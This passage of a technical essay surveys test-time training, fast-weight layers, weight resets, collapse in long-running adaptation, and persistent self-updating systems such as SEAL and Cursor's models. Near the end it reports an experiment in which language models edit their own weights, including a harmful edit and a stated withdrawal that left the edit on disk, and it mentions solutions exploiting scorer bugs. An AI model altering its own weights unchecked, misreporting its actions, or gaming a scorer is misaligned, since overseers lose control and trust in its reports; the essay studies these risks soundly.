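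Training on majority votes among its own attempts raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average single-attempt accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from an American mathematics competition. The model had trained on those 30 problems, but without their answers. The trained model also outperformed a majority vote among the original model's attempts. That vote could only select from answers the original model already produced, while each round of training changed the attempts that went into the next vote.

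The method requires considerable computation. Zuo and colleagues used 64 attempts per problem for each vote, so ten rounds on 30 problems would take 19,200 attempts, each a long piece of written reasoning.

The obvious danger is that the majority may be wrong. Take two problems with two plausible answers each. On one of them the model is right 55% of the time, and on the other 45%:

| | Correct attempts before training | Likely majority | Correct attempts after long training |
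|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 55% | Right answer | Near 100% |
| Problem 2 | 45% | Wrong answer | Near 0% |

Average accuracy is 50% before and after training, but on problem 2 the model now gives the same wrong answer nearly every time. Before training, someone who sampled several answers would have seen them disagree and known to be careful. After training, the answers agree, but this isn't evidence that they are right.

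Zuo and colleagues argue that the method can work even when many of the votes are wrong, because wrong answers to hard problems tend to be scattered. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 5 are correct, 16 share one wrong answer and the other 79 are all different and wrong. The shared wrong answer wins the vote, but the 79 scattered attempts correctly receive no reward, so 79 of the 100 rewards are accurate. Discouraging those attempts may improve the model's reasoning in general, although on this problem every positive reward goes to the same wrong answer.

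The gains on AIME show that the good votes outweighed the bad ones there, but not that the method is safe on a problem where a model has a systematic misconception. In that case the model's wrong answers agree with each other, so more attempts only make the wrong majority more certain. Zuo and colleagues also trained on the whole set of problems together, so a wrong lesson from one problem could carry over to the others.

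### Training for one exceptional solution

Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoided the vote by choosing problems where a program can score any proposed solution. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains a model on one open problem at a time. It also keeps earlier solutions and starts many of the new attempts from the most promising ones.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which is the wrong goal when only the best solution counts. Suppose one approach always scores 0.6, while a riskier one scores 0.9 in one attempt out of ten and 0.3 in the rest. The risky approach averages only 0.36, so ordinary training would make the model use it less, even though it is the only one that reaches 0.9.

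TTT-Discover instead maximises

log E[exp(*βR*)]

where *R* is the reward, E is the average over attempts and *β* controls how much the best attempts dominate. Dividing the result by *β* puts it back on the scale of the rewards. With *β* = 20, the safe approach is still worth 0.6, but the risky one is now worth about 0.79. As *β* grows, the value approaches the single best score. A very large *β* would make the training depend on one lucky attempt, so the method adjusts *β* as it goes.

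One test was a problem Paul Erdős posed about dividing the whole numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two groups of equal size. Each possible difference has a count, which is the number of pairs, with one number from each group, that differ by that amount. The aim is to make the largest count as small as possible. Mathematicians study the limit of this smallest possible value divided by *n*, and a good construction proves an upper bound on that limit. The previous best bound was 0.380924, from Google's AlphaEvolve, which searches with a language model whose weights stay fixed. TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876. Sampling the same number of solutions from the same model without training gave a worse bound.

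The method also produced programs for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier ones, and it set new records on past programming contests and a problem in single-cell data analysis. Yuksekgonul and colleagues got all these results with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for a few hundred dollars per problem. That is over a thousand times what NVARC spent per ARC puzzle, but it can be cheap for a result that people will keep using.

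Using a scoring program avoids the risk of training on a wrong majority answer, but the program can have flaws. If a solution gets a high score by exploiting a bug, training makes the model produce more like it. The emphasis on the very best scores increases this risk, because a single successful exploit can dominate the update. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had experts or contest organisers review their solutions. This safeguard is practical here because the output is one construction or program, which people can check without trusting the model that found it.

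## Is a layer that updates its weights learning, or only remembering?

Fine-tuning a model on one puzzle is plainly training. The updates inside a TTT layer or a Titans memory are harder to classify, because the same equations describe both a layer that trains a small model on the text and a recurrent network whose state is a matrix.

### One update, two descriptions

With a step size of 1, the delta rule is

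*W* ← *W* − (*Wk* − *v*)*k*ᵀ

Written this way, it is a gradient step on the memory's error. Multiplying out the brackets gives

*W* ← *W*(*I* − *kk*ᵀ) + *vk*ᵀ

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. This is the standard form of a linear recurrent layer: the old state times a transition matrix, plus new input. Irie and Gershman list both forms among the basic facts about the delta rule.

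Learning and remembering describe the same arithmetic here, so researchers cannot tell from the layer's outputs which description is right. But they can test which one better predicts what happens when they alter the layer.

The case for calling it training is that the inner loop has data, a loss and an optimiser, and that ideas from ordinary training have improved it. Sun and colleagues got their largest single gain from taking more gradient steps, and Titans uses momentum and forgetting, which are standard parts of optimisers. When the memory has several layers, the update can't be reduced to a simple transition matrix, so the gradient step is also the shortest way to describe it.

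One argument for calling the changing weights a recurrent state is that an LSTM also updates its state after every token, using a rule it learned in training, and nobody says that an LSTM retrains itself. The outer loop sets the keys, values and step sizes to improve next-token prediction, so the inner loss may be only a means to that end. This description even fits TTT-E2E, which Tandon and colleagues note can count as a recurrent network with a single recurrent layer, whose state is all the weights that change.

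### Training the memory backwards

If a TTT layer works by memorising pairs of keys and values, the model's performance should rise and fall with how well the layer memorises them. Liu and colleagues tested this on a language model with 760 million parameters and a smaller model that renders new views of a scene, both using LaCT, and on an image classifier called ViTTT.

The first experiment added extra inner gradient steps at inference, without retraining the model. The inner loss fell, as expected, but text prediction and rendering got steadily worse.

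They then trained models from scratch with the sign of every inner update reversed, so that each step made the memory's fit worse. In another version, the memory received the key in place of the query:

| Version | Text perplexity (lower is better) | Rendering quality in decibels (higher is better) | Images classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34 |
| Reversed updates | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61 |
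| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that these layers do not store and retrieve pairs in the way their designers describe. Their results are striking, but some support that conclusion better than others.

Liu and colleagues explain that extra steps do harm because the rest of the network had learned to use a memory updated for a set number of steps, and more steps changed what it received. This shows that the inner loss is a poor measure of how useful the memory is.

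The reversed updates are weaker evidence against the idea that the layer is a memory than they seem. LaCT and ViTTT both use the negative dot product of the memory's output and *v* as their loss, and raising that loss for *v* is the same as lowering it for −*v*. The reversed memory therefore stores −*v*, and the outer loop can correct the sign elsewhere in the network.

With squared error, a change of sign would not be enough. Reversing the delta rule gives *W* ← *W* + (*Wk* − *v*)*k*ᵀ, which for a key of length 1 changes the memory's output from *Wk* to 2*Wk* − *v*. The old content would double each time the key appeared again, instead of being corrected. None of the three models had a memory of this kind, so the experiment is weak evidence about DeltaNet, TTT-Linear or Titans.

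Independent work supports the result with keys in place of queries. Tandon and colleagues simplified a similar layer so that it output the memory's prediction for the key, made before the update. The loss rose from 2.818 to 2.819, a difference they treat as noise. They suggest that sliding-window attention already supplies the local context. A memory can be useful without separate queries, because each token can still retrieve what earlier tokens with similar keys stored. But the result is evidence against the usual account, in which the query has a different role from the key.

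### The linear-attention theorem

Liu and colleagues explain these results with a theorem. Suppose the memory's last layer is a matrix *W* with no added constant, so that *f*(*x*) = *Wφ*(*x*), where *φ* stands for all the earlier layers. The memory takes one gradient step, with step size *η*, on a loss that depends on its output for the key *k*. Its output for a query *q* is then

*Wφ*′(*q*) + *g* × (*φ*(*k*) · *φ*′(*q*))

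Here *φ*′ is the earlier layers after the step, and *g* is −*η* times the gradient of the loss with respect to *f*(*k*). The second term has the form of linear attention, with a value *g* multiplied by the match between a key *φ*(*k*) and a query *φ*′(*q*). The proof is short:

1. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to *W* is the gradient with respect to *f*(*k*), times *φ*(*k*)ᵀ.
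2. One step therefore changes *W* to *W* + *gφ*(*k*)ᵀ.
3. Multiplying the new matrix by *φ*′(*q*) gives the formula above.

The two-entry memory has no earlier layers, and its second step has *g* = (−1.2, 0.4). The overlap between *k*₁ and *k*₂ is 0.6, so querying the memory with *k*₁ returns (2, 1) + 0.6 × (−1.2, 0.4) = (1.28, 1.24), as before.

Repeating the argument for every token gives the starting weights plus a sum with one term per token. Momentum only rescales the terms. Liu and colleagues expect the theorem to cover Titans too, but they did not test that model.

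"Linear attention" has a broader meaning here than usual. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) pointed out that what DeltaNet writes to memory depends on what the memory already holds, and the theorem includes that dependence in *g*.

This dependence can greatly affect accuracy. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to repeat a sequence backwards, look up stored pairs and keep track of several stacks of items. Their delta-rule layer had the highest accuracy on all three tasks. Mamba-2, which forgets old content but doesn't subtract the memory's own prediction, failed on all three.

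A similar theorem covers ordinary training. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, show that any linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to its starting weights plus linear attention over its entire training history. The keys are the inputs the layer received in training, and the values are its error signals. The mathematics dates from the 1960s. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) treats gradient descent as a way to compress these key-value pairs into a fixed-size state.

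If being rewritable as linear attention ruled out learning, then pretraining a language model wouldn't count as learning either. The theorem helps simplify TTT layers and speed them up, but it can't settle whether they learn.

It also leaves out several of the methods covered so far, because it applies only to layers that train on keys and values and whose memory has a linear last layer. TTT-E2E trains on the next-token loss, so its inner loss measures the task itself and can't be dismissed as irrelevant. Fine-tuning on a single puzzle changes adapters over as many as 250 steps. The result from Irie and colleagues still holds for each linear layer in such a network, but it doesn't reduce the whole network to one attention operation.

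### How much the extra parts add

Liu and colleagues also removed parts of LaCT one after another until only plain linear attention was left. Each row includes all the changes above it:

| Change | Perplexity | Tokens per second through the layer (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| LaCT as published | 16.43 | 4.3 |
| Update only the memory's last layer | 15.93 | 10.6 |
| Remove the rescaling of weights after each update | 16.31 | 11.0 |
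| Replace the multi-layer memory with one matrix | 16.23 | 13.0 |
| Remove the separate step size for each token | 16.12 | 13.3 |
| Remove momentum | 15.97 | 14.4 |
| Remove Muon's evening-out of updates | 16.80 | 89.7 |

These speeds are for processing tokens in sequence. Some of the simpler versions can also run in parallel, which is faster still.

Linear attention's perplexity is 0.37 points worse than the published method's and 0.87 points worse than the best version's. Liu and colleagues call the remaining advantage marginal. But the smaller gap is about 0.022 in loss, which is more than the 0.013 improvement Tandon and colleagues got by switching to the next-token loss, though they used a different model and data.

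Most of the other parts seem to add little on text. Removing the Muon step causes the largest drop. This step is also the hardest to describe as linear attention, because Muon evens out the combined update for a whole chunk rather than adjusting each token's contribution and adding up the results. The deeper memory also helped with rendering, and ParaTTT's deep memory beat two linear ones on text, so it is too early to say that depth is useless.

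### A prompt as a weight update

The distinction between weights and context also seems blurred when the weights stay fixed. A frozen Transformer can learn a task from examples in its prompt, and *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that the prompt has exactly the same effect as a change to the model's weights.

In a Transformer block, the output of attention goes into a feed-forward layer. Let *W* be that layer's first matrix, *a* the output of attention for the current token without the prompt, and *δ* the difference the prompt makes. Consider the weight change

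Δ*W* = (*Wδ*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

Multiplying Δ*W* by *a* gives *Wδ*. So (*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *W*(*a* + *δ*), which is what the layer computes when the prompt is present. Like a delta-rule update, Δ*W* is one list of numbers times the transpose of another.

For example, suppose attention passes on a single number, which is multiplied by a weight of 3. For one token, attention gives 2 without the prompt and 5 with it, so the result with the prompt is 15. Getting 15 without the prompt would take a weight of 7.5. For another token, attention gives 1 without the prompt and 2 with it, so the result with the prompt is 6, which would take a weight of 6 to match without it. No single weight can reproduce the prompt's effect on both tokens, even though they follow the same prompt.

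Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the hardware never performs it. In a ten-layer Transformer trained on simple regression problems, the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the text and to later blocks. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for a block modelled on Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models.

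An exact equivalence like this doesn't show that the model is running gradient descent on the prompt, because, as Dherin and colleagues point out, any series of additions to a matrix can be written as gradient descent on some loss chosen afterwards. Their better evidence is a comparison with real fine-tuning on the same regression examples. Both reduced the error in similar ways, and their weight changes pointed in similar directions. It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) lists several competing explanations of in-context learning and cites a 2022 finding that much of the benefit of examples comes from showing the format and the possible labels.

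A prompt still differs from a fast-weight memory. After processing a text, a TTT layer has one set of changed weights, which it uses for every query until the next update. With ordinary attention, the equivalent weight change is different for each token. Dherin and colleagues tried to replace a prompt with one fixed change, fitted to as many as 100 sample queries in a one-layer model. This change came close to matching the full prompt's effect on new queries, but they conclude that for Transformers in general, a single change can only approximate that effect.

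With linear attention, this difference disappears too, because everything the layer keeps from the prompt fits into one matrix, the sum of *vk*ᵀ.

### Where to draw the line

Where the numbers are stored does not reliably separate weights from context, although weights come in the checkpoint and context sits in the chip's working memory. A linear-attention layer can keep its record as a list of keys and values, which looks like context, or add them up into a matrix, which looks like weights, and its outputs are the same either way. An operator can also save either the list or the matrix to disk, as with MoNe's fast weights.

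*Whether the weights are reset* matters more in practice, but the operator chooses that. ETT restores the original weights after each document and dynamic evaluation does not, but it would be odd to say that only one of them changes weights.

*Whether the change can be undone* depends on whether the goal is to restore the starting state or to remove one item. Restoring a saved copy of the starting values reverses everything, in a cache or a network. Removing one item from the middle of a text is much harder. In the two-entry memory, the corrections were (2, 1) for *k*₁ and (−1.2, 0.4) for *k*₂. Subtracting the first one leaves a memory that returns (−1.2, 0.4) for *k*₂, but if the first pair had never arrived, it would return (0, 1). A trace of the first pair remains because the second correction depended partly on it. Linear attention doesn't have this problem within a single layer, but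 a Transformer's cache does, because the keys and values of later tokens depend on the earlier tokens they attended to.

*How far the change reaches* is the most informative of these tests, because researchers can measure it. A delta-rule update has no effect on inputs perpendicular to its key, whereas changes to feed-forward layers late in a network can affect many kinds of text. Another reasonable test of learning, as opposed to remembering, is whether the model has improved at anything beyond the material it stored.

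By that test, MoNe mostly remembers, since it succeeds at recalling what a document contained. Puzzle fine-tuning looks like learning, because practice on altered copies helped the model solve a test grid it had not trained on. TTT-E2E also counts as learning, since its updates improved prediction but left it unable to recall the passkey. However, a frozen model that works out a new rule from examples in its prompt also counts as learning by this test. Learning and remembering are therefore different behaviours, but the distinction doesn't match the one between weights and context.

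### Released models that already do this

Delta-rule layers are no longer experimental. Kimi Linear, which Moonshot released in October 2025, has 48 billion parameters and uses a refinement of Gated DeltaNet called Kimi Delta Attention. Gated DeltaNet forgets by shrinking its whole matrix by one factor, while Kimi Delta Attention applies a separate factor to each dimension of the key, so it can keep some content and forget the rest.

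The model has three such layers for every layer of full attention. In a comparison of smaller models, this mix had a validation perplexity of 5.65, against 5.77 for full attention alone and 5.82 for a mix with 15 delta-rule layers per attention layer.

Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3 is built on the same layer, according to Kimi's announcement. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls it essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. The Chinese news site IT之家 (2026) reports in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* that K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, started from K3 and replaced some of the full-attention layers with a sparser kind. Other developers use similar designs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with the same three-to-one mix and notes that Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet.

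*Kimi Linear*, a paper by Moonshot's researchers, describes the delta rule as online gradient descent and the forgetting gate as weight decay on fast weights. On that description, Kimi K3 changes some of its weights with every token it reads or writes, and has done so for every user since its release. K3 can also be described as a partly recurrent network with frozen weights. In Kimi Linear, each unit of the layer stores a matrix of 128 by 128 numbers, however long the text is. The contents of that matrix come from the user's text and are not in the released checkpoint, which affects what an audit can cover.

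## When do the changes end with one input, and when do they persist?

Whether the text stored in Kimi K3's fast weights can affect a later conversation depends on when the software running the model clears them. Across the methods covered so far, and a few that aim at permanent changes, a weight change can last for:

- one sequence, such as a document or a conversation
- one task, such as a puzzle
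- one session, meaning a run of inputs that the system handles one after another
- one user, across sessions
- all users of the model

The changes in ParaTTT's memory last for only one sequence, because Loo and colleagues reset them to zero at the start of each new one. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, makes lasting changes to its coding model by training it on what users do, then gives every user the updated model. Two research methods also aim at lasting changes. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, in which a language model writes its own training data. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a model edits its weights directly, without any training.

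| Lasts for | Method | What changes | Signal | Where the change is stored | When it resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence | ParaTTT | A small memory network in each layer | Error in returning stored values | The layer's running state | At the start of every sequence |
| One sequence | In-Place TTT | One matrix in every sixth block | Representations of nearby tokens | The running copy of the model | At the end of each document |
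| One task | Puzzle fine-tuning | An adapter | Loss on the puzzle's worked examples | A separate adapter for each puzzle | Before the next puzzle |
| One task | CompressARC (Liao and Gu) | A whole small network | Length of the puzzle's description | A separate network for each puzzle | Before the next puzzle |
| One session | MoNe | 14 million fast weights | A learned writing rule applied to a document | The running state, or a saved file | When the operator discards it |
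| One session | Online test-time training for images | The early layers of a classifier | Guessing how far an image has been rotated | The running copy of the model | Not during the stream of images |
| All users | Cursor's coding model | All weights | Rewards drawn from user behaviour | A new checkpoint | No reset; the next checkpoint builds on it |
| All users of the edited model | Self-rewriting (Fan and colleagues) | A few matrices or settings | The model's own tests on practice problems | A saved edit | Each editing session starts from the original weights, but an accepted edit stays in use |
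| All users of the updated model | SEAL | The model's weights | Loss on text the model wrote | The updated model | No reset; the update is meant to last |

The table has no entry for changes that persist for one user. Such an entry would include an adapter that an operator saved and reloaded whenever the same person came back, but not the memories that chat assistants keep about their users, because those memories don't change the weights.

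### The software decides when to reset

In ParaTTT, each fast weight is a trained starting value plus a change. When a token arrives, the layer shrinks the change slightly and adds a gradient step. This rule does not depend on where one text ends and another begins, so a separate instruction sets the change to zero at the start of each sequence. Without that instruction, the layer would keep updating with the previous user's text still in its memory. The model might then perform worse, because the outer loop trained it to begin from the starting values.

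The one-weight model from the first section shows what is at stake. It starts at *w* = 3, and one step on the example (input 2, answer 10) moves it to 3.8. The next input might resemble the first, or it might come from someone with a different problem:

| Next example | Loss after a reset (*w* = 3) | Loss without a reset (*w* = 3.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Input 2, answer 10 | 16 | 5.76 |
| Input 2, answer 6 | 0 | 2.56 |

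Keeping the change helps if the next input is similar and does harm if it isn't.

### One image or a stream of images

The vision method that gave test-time training its name has one version in which the changes end with each input and another in which they persist. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) built an image classifier whose early layers feed two branches. One branch identifies the object in the picture, and the other predicts whether the picture has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Ordinary training covers both tasks. At test time the system has no label for the object, but it can rotate the picture itself, so the correct angle is always available.

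The standard version of test-time training makes randomly cropped and mirrored copies of a test image and takes ten gradient steps on the rotation task, which change the early layers. It then classifies the object and discards the new weights. The online version takes one step per image, starting from the updated weights from the previous image.

Sun and colleagues tested both on two standard image collections, after damaging the images in 15 ways, such as noise, blur and fog, at the highest severity. The online version worked through one type of damage at a time. These are the percentages of images that each version classified correctly, with the results for damaged images averaged over the 15 types:

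| Version | CIFAR-10, damaged | CIFAR-10, original | ImageNet, damaged | ImageNet, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same training, fixed weights | 66.7 | 91.9 | 14.4 | 69.1 |
| Reset after each image | 69.0 | 92.1 | 16.4 | 69.0 |
| Weights carried on | 79.6 | 91.8 | 33.7 | 68.8 |

On ImageNet images with one kind of random noise, accuracy was 3.1% when the weights were reset after each image and 26.3% when they were not. The online version, which keeps its weight changes, took a tenth as many steps per image, so its advantage must come from the changes made on earlier images. On several types of image damage, its accuracy was still rising after 50,000 images.

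Every image in a stream had the same kind of damage, which made it useful to carry weights over from one image to the next. Sun and colleagues also tried noise that grew gradually, and the online version still did better than fixed weights. They recommend the online version only when conditions stay the same or change smoothly. They were not worried about the model forgetting earlier test images, since it had already classified them, and they even saw forgetting as an advantage. On 13 of the 15 types of damage to CIFAR-10, the online version beat a method that had seen all the unlabelled test images in advance. They attribute this to the other method having to suit both the original and the damaged images, while the online version had to suit only the current images.

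### Collapse on long runs

A classifier in real use can process far more than 50,000 images. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) created runs of 7.5 million images in which one kind of damage slowly fades while another grows, much as fog turns to rain. They tested published methods that keep adapting a classifier as it runs. All but one of the leading methods ended up less accurate than the same classifier with no adaptation, which they define as *collapse*.

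Many of these methods train the classifier to be more confident by reducing the entropy of its predictions. Entropy is high when a prediction is spread over many classes and low when one class dominates. A prediction of 60% dog and 40% cat has an entropy of about 0.67, and 90% dog and 10% cat has about 0.33. Moving from the first prediction to the second is an improvement if the animal is a dog, but if it is a cat, thewrong answer becomes more confident and later steps build on the mistake. A classifier that answered "dog" with complete certainty for every picture would have the lowest possible loss, and collapsed models do assign nearly everything to a few classes.

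Press and colleagues' solution was simply to restore the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. They called it RDumb. These are average accuracies at three levels of difficulty:

| Method | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent (plain entropy reduction) | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA (skips uncertain and repetitive images) | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
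| EATA (ETA with a pull towards the original weights) | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb (ETA's loss with regular resets) | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Tent changes only the scale and shift settings of the network's normalisation layers, so changing even a small set of weights can ruin a model. Pulling the weights back towards their original values, as EATA does, kept ETA from failing in this test, but the method wasn't reliable. On the medium runs with a vision Transformer, EATA scored 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb.

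Language models are partly protected from this kind of collapse because, when a model trains on a user's text, the next token is always a correct target, as the rotation angle is. The risk returns when a model trains on its own output, as TTT-E2E does with the text it generates and TTRL does with its majority votes. Nobody has yet published a comparable run of millions of inputs for those methods.

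### Forgetting, and what a reset throws away

Collapse comes from bad training targets, but catastrophic forgetting can happen even with correct targets if the new data differ from the old. A network uses the same weights for many kinds of input, and a gradient step only lowers the loss on the current data, which doesn't include any damage to other abilities. If the one-weight model trains on (input 2, answer 10) until the error disappears, *w* reaches 5. The model then returns 10 for the example (input 2, answer 6), which it got right at the start.

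A reset fixes both problems, but it also erases anything useful the model has learned since the previous reset. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticises RDumb because accuracy drops sharply after each reset and because no single reset interval is likely to suit every case.

In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) tried to reset less often and less completely. Their system measures how concentrated the model's predictions are in a few classes. When this concentration rises above its recent average, the system restores the original weights in the layers nearest the output, where corruption tends to begin. The further the concentration is above average, the more layers the system restores. A penalty then pulls weights that mattered for earlier images back towards the values they had built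 up before.

They compared this with regular resets, using the same base method, ROID, which already blends its weights with the original ones:

| Method | Hard runs (%) | Repeating conditions, first visit (%) | Repeating conditions, 20th visit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROID alone | 12.5 | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| With regular full resets | 15.4 | 35.6 | 35.8 |
| With adaptive partial resets | 22.2 | 35.7 | 43.0 |

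The last two columns come from a test that repeated the same four types of damage 20 times. A model with regular full resets gained almost nothing from having seen them before, while the model with partial resets gained more than seven points. So some of what accumulates over a long run is worth keeping. Lim and colleagues also found that a more sensitive reset trigger improved accuracy, even though it sometimes reset a model that was adapting correctly.

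*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) argues for avoiding resets. Its method, PeTTA, continuously adjusts how strongly it limits changes to the model, and it outperformed RDumb even when RDumb could reset at the exact moment conditions changed. In Lim and colleagues' tests, however, PeTTA did worse than ROID with regular resets, averaging 21.8% on the long runs compared with 35.1%.

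### How a local change reaches other inputs

A system that resets on schedule can still let one input affect another if it handles them together between resets. With the shared adapter that Akyürek and colleagues tried, for example, training on one task changed the answers to others, for better or worse.

Some later ARC entries depend on this sharing. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* trained a small Transformer from scratch on all the puzzles at once, including the worked examples of the test puzzles but not their answers. Training took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. When the model trained on each puzzle separately, the score fell from 44% to about 20%. Some of that drop comes from losing the ordinary training puzzles, so the full drop overstates how much the test puzzles helped each other. The developer accepts the objection that getting every test puzzle at once is unrealistic,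 and now compares the model only with systems that train in similar ways.

The same model gives each puzzle its own learned list of numbers, called an embedding, which tells the network which puzzle it is working on. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) tested whether what the model learns about a puzzle could be kept in that list alone. He used a network of 7 million parameters that improves its answer by running the same layers repeatedly. He first trained it on 1,280 public puzzles, then continued on the examples of unseen puzzles. Training only the new embeddings solved almost nothing, and adding a LoRA adapter worked less well than changing all the weights. For the 2025 contest he therefore trained the whole network for 12,500 steps on all the hidden puzzles together, so what it learned from each puzzle changed the weights it used for every other puzzle.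 It scored 6.67% on ARC-AGI-2.

Batches cause a similar problem. Sun and colleagues suggest that if several images arrive together, the system can train on all of them before classifying any. Press and colleagues' methods used batches of 64 and also rescaled the network's internal values using the current batch's average and spread. Even without a gradient step, such a classifier can give a different answer for the same photograph when the other 63 change. This is harmless in a laboratory test, but on a server that pools requests from many customers, one customer's images could change another's results.

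Language models with TTT layers normally avoid this by keeping separate fast weights for each text. Lee and colleagues estimated that these take up 1.29 gigabytes per text in the 3-billion-parameter TTT-E2E model, so a server handling 50 texts at once would need about 65 gigabytes for fast weights alone. This memory use gives operators a reason to share fast weights between texts.

A change can also spread through saved state. MoNe saves its fast weights for reuse, so how long a change lasts depends on how the operator manages the files. If the software loads the wrong file, the model answers one customer's question using another customer's document. The original model's weights don't change, so checking them would not reveal the mistake.

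### What a reset can leave behind

Restoring the weights does not always restore everything that affects the next update. The PeTTA paper's implementation of RDumb reset three things: the model's parameters, the optimiser's state, and a bank of stored images used for training. The optimiser's state matters because it often includes a running record of recent gradients. In the Titans example from the section on memory modules, the first token wrote a change of 2, and half of each change carried over to the next token. If the software then set the memory's weight to zero but kept the record of that change, an unrelated next token would still write 1 into the memory, all of it from the text that the reset was supposed to remove.

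Other traces lie outside the learning process. A model that works as an agent may leave notes, files and messages, and the operator may keep logs of its conversations. TTT-Discover also keeps an archive of earlier solutions, so an operator could restore the original weights and still get different results by reusing the archive. These traces affect a model only when something feeds them back to it. People can read them and delete them one at a time, which is much harder with a weight change. But if someone trains a model on a log, deleting the log doesn't undo its effect on the weights.

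### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

When SEAL receives new information, the model writes what Zweiger and colleagues call a self-edit. The self-edit can restate the information in another form, choose training settings, or use tools to produce more data. The system then fine-tunes the model on the self-edit and keeps the new weights.

MIT News compares this to a student making study sheets. The model tries several self-edits, and reinforcement learning rewards the one that improves it the most. The model can also choose its learning rate and how many rounds of training to do. SEAL's inner loop fine-tunes the model, and its outer loop teaches the model to write edits that work. TTT-E2E also has an inner and an outer loop, but SEAL trains on text the model wrote itself, and its changes are meant to last. If a self-edit contains a mistake, the model trains on it, and no scheduled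 reset removes the effect.

### Cursor: a new model every few hours

Cursor describes a cycle that produces a new checkpoint of its coding model, Composer, every five hours. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns them into rewards, and calculates how to adjust all the weights. It acknowledges that the new version may be worse.

Cursor Tab, the company's code-completion system, works on an even shorter cycle of one and a half to two hours, according to *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026). It handles more than 400 million requests a day. The short cycle suits the training method, policy gradient, which needs data from the current version of the model because data from an older version gives a less accurate estimate of how to change the new one.

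The updated Tab model showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit was that programmers saw fewer unwanted suggestions.

This is continual learning rather than test-time training in the narrow sense, but it is the most persistent case in the table. One programmer's behaviour in the morning can slightly change the model's output for every other programmer that afternoon.

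### A model that edits its own weights

Fan and colleagues tested whether a language model could improve its weights by reasoning about them. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, its own graded answers to mathematics problems and a programming environment where it could read and change its weights. The model could run itself 20 times per session to compare answers with and without an edit or to inspect its internal activity. The environment blocked gradients and optimisers, so the model had to write a program for every change.

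The model's main failing was that many answers never finished. In one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times, until it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. In the main experiment, the model first tested its edits on practice problems. The researchers' software then checked the edit it had kept on separate practice problems, and the model chose whether to submit or withdraw it. Over eight sessions it submitted three edits:

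| Session | Edit | Accuracy on 490 unseen problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 57.2 |
| 1 | Raised one setting in 7 linear-attention layers | 57.8 |
| 2 | Changed how the last layer writes along one direction | 61.3 |
| 8 | Raised the same setting as session 1, by less, in all 48 linear-attention layers | 63.8 |

The gain in session 8 is real, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 8.1 points. Most of it probably comes from finishing more answers rather than from better mathematics, since fewer answers ran out of tokens after the edit. This edit, the model's most successful change to its slow weights, was to the "time-step bias", which affects how long its fast weights last. In the usual design of Gated DeltaNet, which this model uses in most of its layers, a higher value makes the fast weights fade faster.

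Each of the eight sessions in Fan and colleagues' experiment started from the original weights, and each accepted edit replaced the one before, so the sessions didn't build on each other. They differed only in their random seed, and the checks compared each edit with the original model, not with the edit already in use. Fan and colleagues write that accuracy "only rises" over the sessions, but that depends on the order of the sessions. In reverse order, accuracy would have gone from 63.8% to 61.3% and then to 57.8%. The experiment shows that a model can find a lasting improvement to itself, but not that it can keep accumulating improvements.

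Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The 9-billion-parameter version submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. If an operator had deployed that edit, the model would have been broken for every user until someone restored the old weights.

In an earlier session, the 27B model's final message withdrew its edit and included the code to remove it. But the software did not run code in final messages, so the edited matrices stayed on disk. Fan and colleagues counted the edit as withdrawn based on the model's stated decision, though in a deployed system the file left on disk would have mattered more.

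### Long context or lasting updates?

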